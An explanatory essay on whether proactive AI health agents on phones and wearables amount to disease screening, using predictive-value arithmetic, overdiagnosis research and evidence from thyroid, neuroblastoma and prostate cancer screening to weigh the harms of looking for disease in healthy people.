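# Proactive AI Health Agents and Overdiagnosis: When Should an Agent Look for Disease in a Healthy Person?

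## What is a proactive AI health agent, and why does it count as screening?

A proactive AI health agent is a program that reads a person's medical records, test results and sensor data, then analyzes their health, sends a message or takes an action without anyone asking it to at that moment. Technology companies released early versions to the public in 2026, on phones and watches that many healthy people already own. Such a program does what doctors have long called screening, which means looking for disease, or risk of disease, in people who have no symptoms of it.

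In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old woman who feels fine wears a watch to track her running and has linked her hospital records to an assistant on her phone. Over ten weeks, her resting heart rate rises by six beats a minute and her breathing during sleep gets slightly faster. One of her parents had lung cancer. Although she has not asked about her lungs, the assistant messages her about the changes and suggests a chest CT scan. The scan might catch a tumour while surgeons can still remove it, but it is much more likely to show nothing, or a small spot that turns out, after a second scan and perhaps a biopsy, to be an old scar.

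*I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* describes a milder real case. Its author, the technology reviewer Boxall (2026), booked a medical appointment partly because of data from wearable devices. The doctors, nurses and paramedics Boxall saw called the devices unreliable, ran their own tests and found no issues. Boxall admits that this is one anecdote and still thinks the push to get checked was good, but wonders whether years of increasingly detailed data had made small and possibly meaningless changes too noticeable.

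### Diagnosis and screening

When a patient sees a doctor about a six-week cough and the doctor orders a chest scan, the doctor is diagnosing. The cough makes disease more likely than it is in a random passer-by, and the patient wants an explanation whatever the tests show. Offering the same scan to the runner is screening. She probably has no disease, and she has no discomfort for a treatment to relieve. If the scan leads to harm, she would have avoided that harm had nobody suggested it. She might benefit from finding a disease early, since doctors can cure some diseases more easily before symptoms appear, but most people who are screened don't have the disease and so can't benefit in this way. For screening to be worthwhile, large benefits to a few people have to outweigh small harms to many and serious harms to some.

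Companies tend to avoid the word "screening." *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) announced a set of background health features for Google's watches and wristbands. According to its footnotes, the blood pressure and insulin resistance features are "not a prescreener" for hypertension or diabetes, and Google intends them for general wellness only. That wording matters legally in the United States. According to *Wearable Technologies* (Government Accountability Office, 2026), the maker's intended use decides whether a wearable counts as a medical device or a wellness device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review wellness devices.

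Intended use determines the legal category, but it seems a poor guide to what happens to the wearer. Thng writes that six in ten people do not realise when their blood pressure has risen, and that the feature helps them spot a persistent rise early, so that they can change their habits, confirm the pattern with a home monitor or consult a professional. The feature therefore looks for risk of disease in people without symptoms, and those it flags can confirm the result with another test. Most of the clinicians and manufacturers GAO interviewed described current wearables similarly, as tools that may identify potential issues or refer users to a clinician for further tests. A tool that sorts apparently healthy people into those who need another test and those who do not is a screening test, whatever intended use its maker states.

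Some unprompted messages do not count as screening. An agent that messages a person with diabetes about their glucose readings is helping to manage a known disease. If a doctor asked for a repeat blood test in March and nobody booked it, an agent that points this out in June is helping to finish a diagnosis already under way. An agent that follows up on chest pain a user mentioned in a chat last week is responding to a reported symptom. Someone could die if the agent stayed silent in such cases, so the doubts about screening do not justify an agent that never sends unprompted messages. Those doubts apply when the agent starts from data alone, in a person with no complaint.

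### Degrees of initiative

Products differ in how much the software does before a person steps in. At the low end, it only answers questions. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, how a new cholesterol result compares with last year's. The user chose the subject, but the answer can still raise a new worry.

Software that sends alerts is more proactive, because it chooses both the subject and the timing. Clinicians and manufacturers told GAO about cardiac monitors already on the market that detect atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke) and notify the wearer.

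An agent can go further and recommend a test. Examples include Google's suggestion that a user confirm a blood pressure trend with a home monitor, and the chest scan in the invented case. Both involve the same degree of initiative, but the stakes are higher for the scan because it exposes the user to radiation and has a fair chance of finding something ambiguous.

The next step is booking or ordering, where the agent reserves a slot at an imaging centre and tells the user afterwards, or asks for approval with a single tap. General-purpose assistants already had the necessary capabilities by late 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the ChatGPT Work browser became able in August to complete tasks on some websites that require the user to sign in. OpenAI also sells always-on assistants called dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example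 of a dot that spots a price drop on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Booking a scan at a clinic would involve nearly the same sequence of steps.

An agent that takes more initiative does not always create more risk of unnecessary medical care. Google's most independent health feature, Breathing Emergency Detection, can call emergency services by itself when a wearer's blood oxygen falls dangerously low and the wearer does not respond. Because it responds to an emergency already under way, it is closer to an alarm than to a screening test. An alert without advice can be worse than a recommendation, because it may leave a worried person to work out the next step alone.

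### From sensor to message

The agent starts by collecting data. Wearables measure movement with accelerometers and blood flow with photoplethysmographs, sensors that shine light into the skin. Makers use their own algorithms to infer what the sensors cannot measure directly, such as sleep stages. Google's coaching assistant, Google Health Coach, also uses weight, skin temperature, menstrual cycle data and, if the user syncs them, medical records. Google says on its help page that enabling the coach gives it access to all health and activity data associated with the account. This data can still be poor. GAO notes that most wellness devices take only periodic samples, to save resources for other functions, and are often worn on the wrist, which is better for comfort than for measurement.

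The agent also needs a memory that holds a numerical baseline of what is normal for this person, along with facts from conversation, such as an injury or a goal. Google's coach automatically saves what users tell it. OpenAI lets ChatGPT form memories from health conversations, though not directly from synced records. Stored facts can become outdated, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that a medication may stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it. An agent using the old list could raise a false alarm about a drug interaction or miss a real problem.

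The agent can then detect possible disease in two ways. Anomaly detection flags new readings that depart from the person's own baseline. Risk forecasting uses patterns learned from other people to estimate how likely the person is to have a condition now or develop it later. Google's insulin resistance feature analyses several weeks of physiological data with a model that the company first trained on more than a trillion minutes of sensor data from five million users. Either way, the software has to turn a continuous signal into a decision about whether to send a message, so somebody has to set a cut-off. Crossing it is equivalent to a positive test. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also alarms more healthy people.

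People GAO interviewed hope that personal baselines will reduce false alarms, since some healthy people have vital signs outside the average range. That is plausible, but a personal baseline also reveals many small changes that a comparison with the population would miss, so the net effect on alarms needs to be measured.

A language model then turns the flag into advice. It combines the number with the records, picks an explanation, writes the message and may also choose which test to recommend. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible design, a research prototype built at Google. In it, a controlling program called an orchestrator assigns work to three specialised language-model agents. One plans statistical analyses of the user's data and writes the code to run them. Another interprets the results using medical knowledge and the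 user's records, and a third coaches the user through goals and obstacles. For each question, the orchestrator picks a main agent and supporting ones. The system also reviews its own work and updates its memory.

Heydari and colleagues designed the prototype to answer users' questions, so it acts only when asked. A developer could make it proactive without a new architecture by having an event trigger it instead of a question. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives two examples of such events: the arrival of new medical records and the detection of a new trend in the user's Apple Health data.

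The last component is a set of tools, meaning other software the agent can operate. With only a notification tool, it can send alerts and recommendations, but with a browser and a signed-in account it may also be able to book appointments.

### Products at the end of 2026

Health in ChatGPT became more proactive during 2026. OpenAI announced it on 7 January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), tested it with a limited group and opened it to adults in the United States on 23 July. At that point, OpenAI described a service that responded to questions from users who had connected Apple Health or hospital records. By default, ChatGPT asked permission before using the data. According to the help page, ChatGPT may now send "proactive updates", and since September new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. OpenAI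 still states that it does not intend the service for diagnosis or treatment.

The service reached Android in November, as Schwartz (2026) reported on the 24th in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. Three days later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that dots could use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions, though the health feature was still limited to the United States. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week, but only some of them will have connected any records.

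Google's coach was proactive from the start. Google released it globally in May as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription, and advertised "proactive insights" and nudges on the app's main screen. Users can turn off its push notifications. Google states that the coach cannot analyse diagnostic images or assess photos of physical symptoms, which limits its use for screening. The Health Guardian features that Thng announced in August are closer to disease detection. They run continuously in the background, deliver a monthly summary of trends in blood pressure, insulin resistance and breathing during sleep, and send a notification when they detect something that needs attention.

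Makers of rings and other wearables have their own AI advisers. Boxall describes Oura's AI Advisor and Google's coach as software that puts the collected data into context. There is demand for this help. In a British poll of 2,000 adults that Boxall cites, 60% had at some point looked at their data and not understood it. Boxall also observes that these assistants always tell the user to consult a medical professional. That advice is a referral, which is how screening moves a healthy person into medical care.

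None of these products makes medical decisions alone. For an assessment conducted from September 2024 to August 2026, GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed academics, manufacturers, clinicians and others. It found no fully autonomous wearable on the market for clinical decision-making, meaning one that diagnoses or chooses treatment with no clinician involved. The closest is probably a glucose monitor coupled to an insulin pump, which adjusts doses by itself but only within a range that a clinician has set. The interviewees who thought full autonomy was possible said it was at least five years away, and perhaps several decades. That estimate may be wrong, because AI has been advancing quickly.

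GAO's finding is less reassuring than it sounds because GAO looked only at whether devices worn on the body make decisions. An assistant on a phone can lead a healthy person to get a scan just by being persuasive, even though the clinician who orders the scan keeps full formal control.

### What a positive result means

To estimate how often such a message would be right, suppose an agent checks 10,000 apparently healthy people for a disease that 1% of them have. The check has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people with the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it gives a negative result for 95% of the people without it.

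| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a message | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Agent stays silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 are false positives: the result indicates disease in people who do not have it. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. More than five in six of the messages are wrong, from a test that a marketing department could truthfully call 95% specific. In general,

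$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

where prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease. Most of the trouble comes from prevalence. Use the identical test in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, because symptoms brought them there, and the predictive value rises to about 89%. That is the numerical difference between diagnosing and screening, and it is why good results among patients say little about how an agent will do among the well.

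Among healthy people, better specificity raises the predictive value much more than better sensitivity does. Catching all 100 cases would raise it only to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would lift it to 48%.

Ten of the people in the bottom row, who get no message, have the disease, and some of them may take the silence to mean they are healthy. But without the agent, all 100 people with the disease would have stayed unaware of it for the time being.

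Whether a 15% predictive value is acceptable depends on what follows a positive result. In medicine, a cascade is the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one result sets off. If the next step is a week of readings with a home blood pressure cuff, 495 false positives take up some time and cause some worry. If it is a biopsy, the burden is more serious. Scans can also produce an incidental finding, an abnormality the doctor wasn't looking for, as when the runner's chest scan shows a lump on her thyroid. That lump can start a separate cascade unrelated to her heart rate or her lungs.

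Some of the 90 people with true positive results may have a form of the disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, so finding it may not have helped them. The table shows only whether they have the disease.

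## How can a correct early diagnosis do harm?

Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a diagnosis is correct but the condition would never have caused the person symptoms or death. Treatment can't help that person, yet its side effects are as bad as in anyone else. A man with a harmless prostate tumour can end up incontinent or impotent after an operation he did not need. People who put off treatment also face harms. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* lists fear, stigma, trouble with life or health insurance, and the burden of repeated tests.

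### How a real cancer can be harmless

The word "cancer" describes how cells look under a microscope at one moment, and cells that look alike can behave very differently later. Welch and Black (2010), in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, describe two ways a genuine cancer can do no harm. It may stop growing or even shrink, for example because it outgrows its blood supply or the immune system contains it. Or it may grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first.

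Doctors in Japan have watched some cancers shrink without treatment. After a national programme began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, diagnoses in the screened age group rose almost fivefold. Some worried oncologists then offered 17 couples the choice of leaving their baby's small tumour untreated. Eleven accepted, and all eleven tumours shrank.

Whether a slow tumour is harmless also depends on who has it. A tumour that needs eight more years to cause symptoms threatens a healthy 50-year-old but will probably never matter for a frail 88-year-old. Welch and Black point out that even a fast-growing cancer can be harmless in this sense if a test finds it when it is tiny or when the patient has little time left. Earlier detection therefore increases overdiagnosis even if the test makes no mistakes, because the person has more time to die of something else first.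 The same reasoning applies outside cancer, and *Screening and overdiagnosis* gives high blood pressure, diabetes and osteoporosis as examples.

### How much undetected disease there is

Pathologists can estimate how common undiagnosed disease is by examining the organs of people who died of other causes. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis of 29 autopsy studies of men with no known prostate cancer. The analysis estimated that 5% of men under 30 had the disease, rising to 59% of men over 79.

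Pathologists find thyroid cancer in more people at autopsy when they examine the gland more thoroughly. *Prevalence of differentiated thyroid cancer in autopsy studies over six decades* (Furuya-Kanamori, Bell and colleagues, 2016) pooled 12,834 autopsies. Pathologists who examined part of the gland found cancer in 4.1% of people, and those who examined all of it found cancer in 11.2%. Finnish researchers cited by Welch and Black took a slice every 2.5 millimetres and found cancer in 36% of adults. Many of the tumours were smaller than the width of a slice, so the researchers reckoned that thin enough slices would reveal cancer in nearly everyone.

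Welch and Black compare this pool with the lifetime risk that the cancer will kill the person or spread to other organs. The difference between the two, divided by the pool, is a rough estimate of the share of cases that would be overdiagnosed if tests found every one.

| Cancer | People with undetected cancer | Lifetime risk of death or spread | Overdiagnosed share if tests found every case |
|---|---|---|---|
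| Prostate, men over 60 | 30–70% | 4% | 87–94% |
| Thyroid, adults aged 50–70 | 36–100% | 0.1% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Breast, women aged 40–70 | 7–39% | 4% | 43–90% |

No screening test finds every case, so actual rates should be lower. The thyroid result hardly depends on the extreme Finnish figure, since starting from 4.1% still gives about 98%. The breast figures are less certain. *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* put undetected invasive cancer at only 0.85% of women, and in-situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) at 8.9%. Pathologists who examined more tissue found far more in-situ disease but hardly any more invasive cancer.

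Some undetected prostate cancers are dangerous. Kimura, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Global Trends of Latent Prostate Cancer in Autopsy Studies*, report that a significant proportion of the prostate cancers found at autopsy were high-grade or advanced. Andrèn, Garmo and colleagues (2008), in *Incidence and mortality of incidental prostate cancer*, studied Swedish men whose surgeons found cancer while operating on a supposedly benign enlarged prostate. Of these men, 26.6% died of the cancer. They had prostate problems serious enough for surgery, so they may not resemble healthy men with a chance finding, but the result is a reason not to ignore every cancer found by accident.

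### False alarms, wrong labels and wider definitions

Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive because further tests confirm the disease instead of ruling it out. It also differs from misdiagnosis, in which the patient gets the wrong diagnosis. PHG Foundation's *My healthy future* gives the example of a doctor who attributes a patient's breathlessness to heart failure when the cause is pneumonia. A more accurate test would reduce false positives and misdiagnoses, but it could easily increase overdiagnosis because it would detect more of the small, slow-growing tumours that pathologists find at autopsy.

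Overdiagnosis can also increase without any new test, if a committee widens the definition of a disease. Prediabetes means blood sugar above the normal range but below the range for diabetes. If the committee lowers the bottom of the prediabetes range, many people acquire a diagnosis although nothing in their bodies has changed. Some may benefit, if treatment at that level prevents later illness, but others would never have developed diabetes. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) reports that the panels that change disease definitions typically do not evaluate the harm of overdiagnosis, and that many of their members have serious conflicts of interest.

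The two routes to overdiagnosis call for different remedies. A doctor or an agent can detect fewer harmless abnormalities by looking less often or by ignoring findings below a certain size. If a disease is defined too widely, looking less often does little, and someone has to show at what level treatment starts to help. Google's insulin resistance feature could contribute to overdiagnosis by either route, because it looks for small changes and insulin resistance is a matter of degree.

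Definitions can also shift without a committee. Semsarian and colleagues describe a study in which a pathologist re-examined 499 prostates removed between 1985 and 1995 and gave 66% of them a more serious grade, by modern standards, than they had originally received. Some doctors now want to narrow the definition of cancer to exclude the lowest-grade prostate lesions, hoping that fewer men will choose treatment they don't need. Pathologists who object say that biopsies miss a worse tumour nearby in up to 30% of cases, and that men may skip their check-ups if the word "cancer" isn't on their records.

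### Why survival rates mislead

Screening can raise five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, without postponing any deaths. People often cite this statistic to defend early detection.

Consider a man who will die of cancer at 70 regardless of treatment. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, he lives three more years, too few to count as a five-year survivor. If screening finds the same cancer at 60, he counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70 and spends seven more years as a cancer patient. The seven years by which screening brought the diagnosis forward are called lead time, and the false impression that he lived longer is called lead-time bias.

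Length-time bias arises because screening is more likely to catch slow tumours. Suppose 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones become detectable in a town every year, and the fast ones cause symptoms after six months and the slow ones after four years. On any given day, about 50 fast tumours and 400 slow ones are detectable but not yet causing symptoms, so a single round of screening catches eight slow tumours for every fast one. Patients with screen-detected cancers will then outlive patients who came in with symptoms, even if early treatment does nothing.

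Overdiagnosis further distorts survival rates by adding patients the disease would never have killed. Suppose 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then finds harmless cancers in another 2,000 people. If none of them die of other causes, 2,400 of 3,000 patients are alive after five years, and the survival rate rises to 80% even though the same 600 people have died. In Dartmouth Medicine's *hunting too hard*, Black warns that doctors see harmless cancers do well after treatment and "falsely attribute their good behavior to our treatment."

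Something like this seems to have happened in the Mayo Lung Project, a trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests for lung cancer. Patients in the screened group survived longer after diagnosis. According to *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, researchers took this as a sign that screening had found some lesions of little clinical importance. The screened group had 46 more cancers than the control group, and Welch and Black report that this excess persisted through many more years of follow-up.

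A fairer measure is the number of deaths from the disease among everyone offered screening, compared with a similar group not offered it. Finding more harmless cancers does not change that number. In the example with 3,000 patients, 600 people die with or without screening.

### Why overdiagnosis looks like success

To prove that a particular person was overdiagnosed, doctors would have to leave the disease untreated until the person died of something else. They almost never do this, because at diagnosis they cannot tell a harmless cancer from a dangerous one.

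In active surveillance, men with low-risk prostate cancer have regular tests and start treatment only if the cancer seems to progress. In four recent studies that Semsarian and colleagues reviewed, at most 0.1% of the men died of prostate cancer during follow-up of up to 15 years. But in earlier studies, 45% to 66% of the men had started treatment within 15 years, a few of them without a medical reason.

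After treatment, an overdiagnosed person looks the same as someone who was cured. A false positive at least leaves some evidence of the mistake, because the follow-up test comes back negative. With overdiagnosis, the patient, the doctor and the patient's friends may all believe that the test saved a life. Welch and Black describe a "popularity paradox" in which a test becomes more popular the more overdiagnosis it causes, because more people believe they owe it their lives.

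This is a problem for any AI system that learns from confirmed diagnoses. In this invented example, a company tests two versions of a health agent on 10,000 users each.

| | Cautious version | Eager version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cancers found | 45 | 47 |
| Harmless cancers found | 5 | 43 |
| Confirmed diagnoses | 50 | 90 |

The company can see only the bottom row. By that measure the eager version looks nearly twice as good, although it found just two more dangerous cancers and turned 38 more people into cancer patients for no benefit. User ratings would also favour the eager version, since most of those 38 people would be grateful. If engineers keep adjusting the agent to produce more confirmed diagnoses, they will probably push it towards finding harmless disease, and they won't be able to tell from the biopsy reports.

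Length-time bias makes this worse because slow-growing tumours are overrepresented among screen-detected cases, so a model trained on those cases mostly learns to recognise slow disease. The feedback is also lopsided, because users don't thank an agent for withholding a message. A standard accuracy study might not expose the problem. Moynihan and colleagues note that evaluations of diagnostic tests usually measure how well a test detects the presence of a disease, not how well it detects the stages that matter to patients.

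### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Although overdiagnosis can't be seen in a single patient, researchers can estimate it in large groups. The most direct way is to follow the participants in a randomised trial for many years after screening stops. At first the screened group will have more diagnosed cancers, because screening found them early. If all of those cancers were going to cause symptoms, the control group should gradually catch up, so any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

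Ten years into a mammography trial in Malmö, Sweden, doctors had found 741 breast cancers in the screened group and 591 in the control group, a gap of 150. Over the next 15 years, the gap narrowed to 115. Welch and Black count those 115 extra cancers as overdiagnosed, which is 16% of all the cancers in the screened group, or about 24% of those that screening detected.

Population trends offer quicker but weaker evidence. Between 1975 and 2005, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in the United States more than doubled while the death rate barely changed. Better treatment could have offset a real increase in dangerous cancer, but only if the two effects cancelled out almost exactly. The autopsy evidence also counts against a real increase. After accounting for how thoroughly pathologists had examined the gland, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues found no rise in undetected thyroid cancer from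 1970 onward. Still, Stacy Carter (2017) cautions in *Overdiagnosis* that diagnosis rates alone cannot settle whether overdiagnosis is happening, and that researchers also need data on the benefits and harms of the diagnoses.

Researchers who use models try to reconstruct what would have happened without screening. In simplified form, they estimate

$$P(\text{overdiagnosis}) = q + (1 - q) \times P(D < L)$$

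where *q* is the share of screen-detected cancers that would never progress. For the rest, *L* is the lead time and *D* is the time until the person dies of something else, which modellers take from ordinary life tables. If 10% of cancers never progress, and 10% of the other patients die of something else before symptoms would have appeared, the total is 19%. The difficulty is that nobody observes *q* or *L* directly.

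*Quantifying and monitoring overdiagnosis in cancer screening* (Carter, Coletti and Harris, 2015) reviewed 52 studies that used these and related methods. The reviewers considered trial follow-up the least prone to bias, but they found only three studies of this kind, and results from an old trial may not apply to newer screening. They rated 15 of the 21 modelling studies as having a high risk of bias because the modellers had not properly tested how much the results depended on key assumptions. For routine monitoring, they preferred well-conducted studies that compare populations or cohorts with and without screening.

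### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast cancer range from 0% to 54%, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*. Some of that range arises because researchers divide the same number of excess cancers by different totals. The two Malmö percentages, for example, describe the same 115 cancers. Similarly, if a screened group has 1.5 times as many cancers as an unscreened one, the excess is 50% of the number expected without screening but 33% of the number found with it, according to *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*.

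The main dispute over how common overdiagnosis is concerns lead time, the amount of time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. In Fred Hutch's *Getting real(istic) about overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* (2022), the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni argues that the most prominent estimates are too high because they count all the extra cancers found through screening as overdiagnosis. Any reasonable screening test produces extra diagnoses at first, because it finds cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later. When prostate screening spread through the United States around 1990, the number of diagnoses doubled. Counting the whole increase as overdiagnosis would have implied that half of all prostate cancers were overdiagnosed, but Etzioni's team calculated a figure below 20%.

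Correcting for lead time can greatly reduce estimates of overdiagnosis. In an Italian programme that *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* analysed, the excess fell from 36.2% to 4.6%. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, object that one well-known British estimate of more than 30% included no such correction. They also point to a Swedish county where the screened and control groups had identical rates of breast cancer over 29 years. As they partly concede, this evidence is weakened because the control group started screening seven years later, so it could have been overdiagnosed too.

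Correcting for lead time can make estimates of overdiagnosis too low. Carter and colleagues note that most estimates of lead time include overdiagnosed cancers, whose lead times are extremely long. This makes the average too high, so a correction based on it removes some real overdiagnosis. Screening in a control group can also lower the estimate. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up* estimated the excess in a British prostate trial at 11.7% after 15 years, but calculated that it could be as high as 20.1% if many men in the control group had arranged their own tests.

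Etzioni and Roman Gulati defend modelling in *Estimating overdiagnosis is hard* (The Cancer Letter, 2019). They argue that a model need not establish whether a tumour would never cause symptoms or would only take a very long time to do so, if the data are good enough to determine how common long lead times are. In *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (2022), Ryser, Lange, Inoue, Etzioni and others built a model that explicitly allows for cancers that never progress. They estimated from the records of 35,986 women that 15.4% of screen-detected breast cancers are overdiagnosed. Etzioni writes that rates above 25% are highly unlikely.

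The critics seem right that raw excess figures are too high. But their best estimate is that about one in seven screen-detected breast cancers are overdiagnosed, compared with about one in four in the Malmö trial. The two sides are therefore closer than the full range of estimates, from none to 54%, suggests. Either figure is large enough to matter to a healthy woman deciding whether to have a mammogram.

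No comparable estimates exist for proactive health agents. The PHG Foundation describes personalised tests offered outside screening programmes as "completely untested" for overdiagnosis. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* (Baker, 2024) addresses a similar problem with blood tests for many cancers. These tests change so quickly that researchers need answers within a few years. Baker's proposed method requires at least two yearly tests in people of widely varying ages, and works only for cancers that have no conventional screening test. The Malmö result took 25 years, but few companies will run the same version of a health agent for more than a year.

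## What have screening programmes found when harms were counted?

Nobody has run a long trial of a health agent, so the closest evidence comes from cancer screening. Health services have tested millions of people who felt well, and researchers have measured the outcomes. In two cases, testing led to many new diagnoses without any visible fall in deaths.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not cover the thyroid. But neck ultrasound scans were cheap, and *A decade of thyroidology* describes how they spread through routine practice alongside the official tests. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* used the national cancer registry and found that yearly diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. The death rate had been slowly falling since the early 2000s.

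Nobody randomly assigned Koreans to screening, so something else could in principle have caused the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses, but regional and income figures count against that. *A decade of thyroidology* summarises a study by Ahn and colleagues, which found that diagnoses rose in step with local screening rates while mortality stayed low and unchanged. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that richer Koreans had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, but poorer Koreans were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which the paper used as a comparison, richer people had both less disease and fewer deaths. It is hard to think of a pollutant or diet that would cause thyroid cancer mainly in richer people without also causing more deaths among them.

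The harm came from surgery. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that nearly all patients had surgery and about two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed, which means taking hormone tablets for life. About 11% of surgical patients developed hypoparathyroidism, a calcium disorder caused by damage to the small glands behind the thyroid, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. More than 40,000 Koreans were diagnosed with thyroid cancer in 2011. If nearly all of them had surgery, it left more than 4,000 with hypoparathyroidism and about 800 with a paralysed vocal cord.

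In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly objected to scanning healthy people, and thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates the start of the decline in diagnoses to 2012 and points to changes in guidelines. The doctors' objections, which usually get the credit, probably sped up a fall that had already begun. By 2015, insurance records showed 45% fewer diagnoses than at the 2012 peak, and mortality had not changed.

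A later paper, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients and found that mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018. It raises the possibility that doctors overcorrected and began to overlook dangerous cases. They may have, but diagnosing fewer harmless cancers could also explain part of the rise. Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates by adding patients who would not have died of the disease, so reducing it raises the death rate among patients even if no additional person dies.

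### Neuroblastoma in infants

Most infants with neuroblastoma excrete breakdown products of adrenaline-like hormones, so a urine sample is enough to test for it. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, traces the idea to Kyoto, which began testing six-month-olds in 1973. According to a 1984 report from the city, survival among neuroblastoma patients had risen from 17.1% to 72.2%. Japan extended the test nationwide in the mid-1980s, and in 1997 it tested 1.04 million infants, 87% of the country's total, according to *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*.

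Researchers elsewhere wanted to compare screened children with unscreened ones. Quebec screened infants for neuroblastoma from 1989 to 1994, and six of Germany's sixteen states did so from 1995 to 2000, with other provinces and states as controls. *Population Screening for Cancer in High-Income Settings* reports that diagnoses of small tumours rose three- to four-fold where infants were screened. Advanced neuroblastoma stayed as common as before, and mortality fell no faster than in areas where screening was uncommon.

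The German results, which Schilling and colleagues published in 2002, showed little benefit from the test. Nearly 1.5 million children had it at about one year of age. Advanced disease later appeared in 3.7 per 100,000 screened children and 3.8 per 100,000 children in the control states. Death rates were 1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000, respectively. The researchers estimated that screening had overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000. At that rate, Japan's 1997 programme would have overdiagnosed about 70 babies. The true number was probably higher because Japan tested younger babies, whose tumours had had less time to disappear.

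The urine test was good at finding tumours, but it failed because most of those it found were not the kind that kill. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, notes that doctors cure about 90% of children who fall ill before 18 months of age. The deadly form tends to appear later and has often spread by diagnosis, and a urine test at six months does little to find it. Kyoto's survival rate rose because screening added patients who would have been fine without it.

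*Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality Before and After the Cessation of National Mass Screening in Japan* reports that Japanese studies of the programme had inconsistent results, with some finding a benefit. The government stopped the programme in 2003, about three decades after Kyoto's first tests, citing possible overdiagnosis and the lack of evidence that screening reduced deaths.

### Prostate cancer

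Screening for prostate cancer prevents deaths, but there is dispute over whether that benefit justifies the harms. The usual test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that both normal and cancerous prostate cells release into the blood. The largest trial of repeated testing, the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), began in 1993 and enrolled 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report that after a median of 23 years, men invited for screening were 13% less likely to have died of prostate cancer, an absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points, or about two men in every thousand.

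The balance has improved each time the researchers have looked.

| Median follow-up | Men invited to prevent one death | Extra diagnoses (at 9 years, men treated) per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1,410 | 48 |
| 16 years | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 456 | 12 |

The nine-year figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. They underestimate the value of screening, because prostate cancer kills slowly. The prevented deaths take decades to show up, and meanwhile the number of diagnoses in the control group catches up with the number in the screened group. Still, the harm can come years before the benefit. A man may become incontinent at 60, while about three-quarters of prostate cancer deaths in England occur at 75 or later, according to the UK government's *Equality impact assessment* (2026).

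Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* points out that 49% of men in both groups died of other causes, but this is not enough to support its conclusion that detecting prostate cancer does not prolong life. When about half of all participants have died, a difference of two per thousand is too small to distinguish from chance, so we would expect overall mortality to look equal whether or not the benefit is real.

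The British CAP trial tested something closer to a single prompt, inviting about 196,000 men aged 50 to 69 to have one PSA test. Roughly a third of them had it. About 219,000 other men received no invitation. The University of Bristol's *Screening with a PSA test has a small impact on prostate cancer deaths* reports that after 15 years, nearly seven in every 1,000 invited men had died from prostate cancer, compared with nearly eight in every 1,000 uninvited men. The single test also missed some aggressive cancers.

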